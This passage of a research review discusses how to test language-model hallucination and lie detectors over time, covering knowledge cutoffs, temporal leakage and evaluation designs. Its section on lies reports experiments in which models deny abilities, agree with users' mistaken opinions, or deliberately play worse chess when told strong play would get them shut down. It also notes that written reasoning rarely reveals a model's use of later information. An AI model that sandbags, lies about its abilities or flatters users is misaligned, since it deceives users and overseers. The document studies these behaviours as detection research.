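HALT's full title describes the probabilities as a "time series", and Itkin (2026) uses "temporal" in the title *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. Both terms refer to the order of the tokens in a response, not calendar dates. Neither paper tests whether a detector still works on questions about later events.

Itkin's detector takes 33 measurements of each token, such as whether it appears in the source text and what probability a small language model assigns it. A neural network uses the whole sequence to predict which tokens are hallucinated. On RAGTruth, where 5.6% of the tokens are hallucinated, the detector's average AUROC was 0.840. When it was trained without responses from one of the six models that wrote them and tested on that model's responses, the average fell to 0.808, with the lowest score, 0.781,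 on GPT-4.

Itkin also tested transfer between RAGTruth and the English part of PsiloQA, a set of questions and answers in which 53% of the tokens are hallucinated. The last column of the table shows the F1 score from flagging every token as hallucinated, calculated from these percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 0.840 | 0.257 | 0.11 |
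| RAGTruth | PsiloQA | 0.634 | 0.709 | 0.69 |
| PsiloQA | RAGTruth | 0.744 | 0.185 | 0.11 |

The detector's F1 was nearly three times as high on PsiloQA as on RAGTruth, although the detector ranked tokens much less accurately on PsiloQA. F1 was higher almost entirely because a larger share of PsiloQA's tokens are hallucinated, and it was only slightly better than the score from flagging every token.

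However, the change in base rate cannot explain the fall in AUROC, because it would not affect AUROC on its own. The two datasets also differ in their tasks, the models that wrote the responses and the way people or programs labelled them. Any of these differences could have made the detector's measurements less informative.

Detectors transferred better from PsiloQA to RAGTruth than in the other direction. Itkin attributes this to PsiloQA's training set, which has about three times as many hallucinated tokens as RAGTruth's despite having only a third as many responses. But the test sets also differ, and PsiloQA's may be harder. Training on a version of PsiloQA with most of the hallucinated tokens removed would help test Itkin's explanation.

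The RealtimeQA results cannot show how InnerExpert would handle such a large change, because the share of hallucinated answers rose only slightly between the training period and 2026.

### Lies and ignorance

A false answer can also come from a model that has the right information. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, define a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false. To find examples, they asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer, then asked again under pressure to answer differently. In one setting, they told a model playing chess that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, then checked whether it chose a worse move than it otherwise would.

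One dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, including denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion and giving a false explanation for an answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies and changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how hard it is to tell lies from confusion.

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to say whether a response was a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types it included. On the other types, AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training. Training on a wider mix of lie types did not eliminate this difference.

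The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. Training on one kind of denied ability carried over well to the chess setting, which also involves pretending to be less capable, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Like InnerExpert's score on the 2026 news, the 0.95 comes from new examples of a familiar kind.

Larger models often did better without training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly about lies in its own conversations. Some of these cases may have been easy, because in a few settings the prompt includes an explicit instruction to lie, which a detector can read.

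An error about an event after the knowledge cutoff is normally not a lie, because the model never learned the true answer. When OLMoE named Alfonso Cuarón as Director of the Year, its training data almost certainly did not include Greta Gerwig's win. Hopkins and colleagues told their judges not to count honest mistakes as lies. A perfect hallucination detector would flag post-cutoff errors, most of which a perfect lie detector would leave unflagged. Good results on later news are therefore not evidence that a detector can catch lies.

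Refusals can blur this distinction. A model trained to refuse questions about recent events might say it doesn't know about an event it has read about. The labelling rules used by Hopkins and colleagues would count that refusal as a lie if there was clear evidence that the model had the knowledge. But the researchers also suggest that some of the lies in their data may be learned reflexes with no intent to mislead, and this kind of refusal could be one too.

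## Test designs that isolate the effect of time

A test on later news can change several things at once: the topics, the difficulty of the questions, the collection method, and whether the host model could have read about the events. Researchers can separate these effects only by holding some of them constant, for example by putting the same questions to two models with different knowledge cutoffs.

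### Two models and one set of questions

In this invented example, model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's ends in December 2023. Both answer the same questions about events in 2024 and 2025, without being given any evidence.

| | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Model B | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

Model B could not have read about the events of either year, so its fall of 8 points cannot come from passing its own cutoff. The 2025 questions are probably harder. The difference-in-differences method uses B's fall to estimate how far A would have fallen anyway:

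effect of A's cutoff = (A's fall) − (B's fall) = 35 − 8 = 27 points

This assumes that a change in difficulty lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points, which the data cannot confirm. Harder questions might instead make each model lose the same share of its correct answers. Model B lost 27% of its correct answers, and the same proportional loss would lower model A's accuracy from 60% to 44%. The cutoff would then account for only 19 points.

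Dai and colleagues published accuracies that allow this calculation with real data. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 15.8 points between 2022 and 2024, a period that includes its training cutoff. GPT-3.5's cutoff came before both years, and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The difference is 13.7 points, which is probably an overestimate because GPT-3.5 was already closer to the 25% expected from guessing and had less room to fall.

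Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, apply the method to forecasts. Researchers often test forecasting models on past events as though the outcomes were still unknown. A model that has read about an outcome can then do well by remembering it, which Zhang and Stadie call temporal leakage. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Their estimate of the leakage is

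B = Δ(target model) − Δ(control model)

where Δ is the rise in a model's average Brier score from questions before the target's cutoff to questions after it, adjusted to the same mix of questions. The control must not have read about any of the outcomes. It can be less accurate than the target, because a constant difference between the models cancels out, but its accuracy must respond to the date of a question in the same way.

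A very weak control model does not meet this condition. Without evidence, OLMoE answered almost none of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, so its accuracy could hardly drop on harder ones. A researcher who used it as the control would attribute too much of another model's drop in accuracy to the training cutoff.

Forecasts can also get worse over time without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model's training data could have included the outcomes. Four of the five still did better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by as much as 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, since models have more information about the period around their cutoff and that information goes out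 of date.

They also prove that scores from before and after the cutoff cannot be used to separate the effect of leakage from that of recency, however many questions there are. If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85.

Regression discontinuity looks for a sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff. If the model's ability without leakage changes only gradually over time, the jump must come from leakage. This design needs only one model, but it measures leakage only near the cutoff. The jump is also smaller when the model's knowledge tapers off, as it often does.

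Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on twin models, some with outcomes planted in their training data and some without. The methods detected the planted leakage and found none in the clean models. When applied to leading models, the methods found one clear jump. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models where a simple before-and-after comparison had suggested it.

### Training years against test years

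Commercial models with different cutoffs usually also differ in size, data and training methods. Researchers can isolate the effect of time by training otherwise identical models on text from different years and testing each model on every year. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) did this with three collections of web text (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC), the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens from a single year.

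They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives the test text high probability. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction removes the difficulty of the test year. The losses in this table are invented, with the excess loss in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2025 |
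|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.00 (0) | 2.98 (0.08) | 2.96 (0.21) |
| 2020 | 3.05 (0.05) | 2.90 (0) | 2.83 (0.08) |
| 2025 | 3.08 (0.08) | 2.94 (0.04) | 2.75 (0) |

The 2015 model's loss falls slightly over time because the newer text is easier to predict. But the model falls further and further behind models trained on text from the test year.

In all three real collections, the excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close, and it rose smoothly as they moved apart. It was also higher when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the other way round. Models trained on past data are normally used in this harder direction, on text written after their training data.

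Some of this comes from changes in how the data was collected rather than in what people write. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, began to cover more sites. The number of sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. A grid of this kind does not remove the effect of such changes, which may also have affected RealtimeQA.

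Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 versions of existing open models on 12 dated datasets, including medical questions, patents and court decisions. Predicting a model's score from its score the year before gave an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when using the average of all its past scores. Chronos-2, a dedicated forecasting program, reduced the error only to 1.9.

Old averages can also favour the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the best old average for all 11 test years, but Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode performed best in ten of them. Thomas and colleagues did not test detectors, but a detector's most recent test is probably also a better guide than its average over several years.

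### Correcting for change in advance

If data changed steadily, a developer might be able to adjust a model before the change arrived. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested several ways of doing this without future data. They trained models on one month or year of data after another and kept the parameters θ from each stage. One method averages the old and new parameters, and another shrinks the latest ones towards zero to make the model less confident. A third extends the recent trend:

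predicted θ = θ(now) + α · [θ(now) − θ(before)] / Δt

Here Δt is the time between the two stages and α sets how far to extend the trend. If a parameter rose from 0.50 to 0.54 in the past month, an α of one month gives a prediction of 0.58.

No method consistently did better than keeping the latest model. Shrinking the parameters helped with predicting and summarising news text, but not with the four other datasets, which included satellite images and school yearbook photographs. Extending the trend did worse than keeping the latest model. On the news summaries, Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best α, but only as a diagnostic. It was often below one and sometimes negative, which means the parameters should have moved against the trend.

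An earlier method, Time Vectors, had better reported results, but its developers used future data to choose the settings. At each stage, Madaan and colleagues instead chose the settings that would have worked best one stage earlier. Researchers should also set a detector's threshold using only earlier data. If they tune it on labelled answers from 2026, the 2026 score no longer shows how the detector would have performed on unseen news.

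They argue that without an assumption about how the data will change, no method can work in general, because the future can differ from the past in any way. Their experiments cover models of up to 770 million parameters, so larger models might do better.

### News about events that never happened

Tests on real news depend on knowing what each model has read. Glockner and colleagues avoided this in NeoQA by using invented events. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, with 20 to 30 sentences of facts per event and a running record of the people, places and organisations involved. After each event, it proposed several incompatible continuations and a program chose one at random, which made the timeline less likely to follow a real story with the names changed. GPT-4o also wrote 12 articles about each event in four styles, such as "objective" and "sensational".

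Each answerable question depends on particular sentences, and a program tracks which articles contain them. Glockner and colleagues could therefore make a question unanswerable by removing those articles, without changing its wording. Other questions are unanswerable because they contain a false premise or ask for a detail that no article gives. In one timeline, a blogger asks whether a certification programme is robust enough. A model should answer a question about her doubts, but not one about her doubts over the programme's cost, because she never expressed any.

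GPT-4o wrote the answerable questions from source sentences, and the 42.5% that it could not then answer from those sentences were discarded. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 350 of the final test cases, and their majority view matched the reference answer in 94% of them.

Glockner and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each question had seven options, including that it could not be answered. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model cannot do well by always answering or always refusing. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 53.2, compared with 14.3 for random choice.

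When given all the articles, Qwen2.5 32B correctly answered 79.4% of the questions that required it to combine two facts. When an article with one of those facts was missing, it recognised only 41.7% of the time that it could not answer. When the missing fact was the one that linked the question to the answer, 69.7% to 90.7% of the models' errors were the original answer. That answer is right but unsupported, and NeoQA makes it possible to label it as such without checking whether the host already knew it.

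A model can sometimes guess the answers to questions about invented events. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 24.4% of a sample of questions about lengths of time, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options, but 53.6% of questions that combined two facts. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the wording and suspect that the model benefited from the way language models write. A detector test on invented news therefore still needs a question-only baseline.

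The invented timelines also cannot show how topics or sources in real news shift over the years, because GPT-4o wrote them all in the same way. They contain no outdated facts for a host to repeat, and no host can have learned the answers in training. They can therefore test whether a detector flags answers that go beyond the articles, but not whether it can distinguish between facts learned in training and invented ones. Glockner and colleagues also advise against training on NeoQA, because a model might learn patterns in how the dataset's questions were written.

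### Telling a model to forget

An easier approach is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a chosen date. If this worked, questions about past events could replace questions about future ones. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. Only the earlier questions had answers that could have appeared in the models' training data, so if the instruction had worked, the Brier scores on the two sets would have been equal.

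The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the earlier and later questions. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics (33%), perhaps because training data covers major political events so heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, because it recalled that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application.

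Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. Under the instruction, models trained to reason had a larger gap (0.086) than the others (0.064). Yet an automated check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether its answer used information about later events.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can substantially improve a forecast. In a simple model by Zhang and Stadie, memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which cuts the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose a forecast made without memory assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event that later happens, for a score of 0.25. With w = 0.3, the forecast rises to 0.65 and the score falls to 0.1225, a reduction of 51%.

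Li and colleagues also checked whether the later questions were simply harder. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have read the outcomes, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that postdate their cutoffs, the two scored 0.23 and 0.21. The difference-in-differences, which Li and colleagues do not report, is

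(0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088

Each model's error also rose sharply around its own cutoff, and human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). A change in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The models' training data may cover some of the later questions, though. One of these was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and its reasoning mentions a report from 25 November 2024. If the training data also included other outcomes that it was supposed to exclude, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

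Better prompts may narrow the gap between feigned and real ignorance. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports mixed results for simple instructions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall did better than asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, especially on counterfactual questions. But a prompt can do better than others and still not match real ignorance. Feigned ignorance is probably an even worse substitute when testing a detector that reads a host's internal activations, because these may still reflect the training data the host was told to ignore.

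### Testing a detector over time

A test of a detector such as InnerExpert can combine these designs. The table lists each step and the rival explanation it rules out.

| Step | Explanation removed |
|---|---|
| Score unseen questions from the training period as well as later ones | The detector finds this dataset easy or hard whatever the date |
| Score answers with and without evidence separately | The detector recognises whether the host had a passage |
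| Match the base rate | F1 changed because the share of hallucinated answers changed |
| Compare with question-only baselines | The detector recognises topics or dates that go with errors |
| Fix the threshold and the prompt in advance | Someone tuned the detector to later data, or the prompt changed the host's behaviour |
| Repeat over several successive periods | One unusual period produced the result |
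| Use hosts with different cutoffs | New topics caused the change, not the host's missing knowledge |
| Have people check labels from every period | The judge became more or less accurate |

The unseen questions from the training period should be about events the detector did not train on, since near-copies would make the score for that period too high. In Kazei's dataset, an automated check of 400 questions flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates. Researchers should also check each event's date, because some of Kazei's "post-cutoff" answers were already true before the dataset's stated cutoff.

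A detector that does not learn from labelled answers can serve as a control. Suppose a trained detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 on unseen 2025 questions to 0.90 on 2026 questions, while an untrained detector's falls from 0.85 to 0.82. If harder answers affect both equally, they account for 0.03 of the trained detector's fall, and the other 0.02 comes from what it learned in the earlier period. Semantic Energy could serve as the control on OLMoE, but not on Gemma, where it did little better than chance.

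The researcher can weight the later answers within each evidence condition so that their hallucination rate matches that of the earlier answers. If the share of hallucinated answers rises from 80% to 90%, each later hallucinated answer gets a weight of 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 and each later correct answer gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. The unweighted scores are still worth reporting because users will face the actual base rate. Weighting cannot help with the answers OLMoE gives without evidence, because almost none of them are correct.

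The question-only baseline should train on the same questions as the detector. The detector's lead over the baseline in each period is then the most informative figure. If both scores fall but the lead stays the same, the detector has probably lost a shortcut based on topics, while the signals it reads from the host still work.

Unlike InnerExpert's threshold, the threshold should come from earlier answers that the detector has not trained on. A researcher can also find the best threshold for the later answers, but only as a diagnostic. If AUROC is steady and F1 recovers with that threshold, the scores have shifted up or down and the detector needs only a new threshold.

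The date in the prompt can by itself change a host model's behaviour. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that a mid-twentieth-century date lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 18.8 percentage points because the model refused to answer questions. The loss disappeared when the prompt gave the model's cutoff as 1900. Other model families showed no significant loss.

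Fonseca and colleagues presented each question with its own date, so the date and the event changed together. Asking some of the 2024 questions again with a 2026 date would separate their effects, as long as the researcher first replaced phrases such as "this week".

To compare successive periods, the researcher can build a grid like that of Thomas and colleagues. The researcher would train one detector on each half-year of 2024 and 2025, using equal numbers of answers, and test each detector on unseen questions from every half-year up to mid-2026. The grid would be especially useful with Gemma as the host, because its pre-training data ends in January 2025. A detector trained on Gemma's answers about 2024 would learn from news that could have been in that data, and the later tests would use news that could not. A second host whose training data covers all of those years would serve as the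 control for new topics.

The labels need human checks in every period, because a language model used as a judge may be less reliable on events after its own cutoff. Agreement between several such judges is not enough to replace these checks. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared model and human judgments of whether later papers had answered a set of research questions. Leading models agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.60), but two people barely agreed (0.17). When people disagree this much, the categories need fixing before anyone can trust the labels.

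A single half-year may also contain too few questions to detect a change in a detector's performance. Gemma's 365 answers without evidence in 2026 may include only about 53 correct ones, which would give an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.027. If an earlier test set were the same size, the AUROC would have to fall by about 0.075 to be distinguishable from chance. A decline of 0.03 every half-year would be too small to detect from one half-year to the next, but after two years it would total 0.12, enough to detect.
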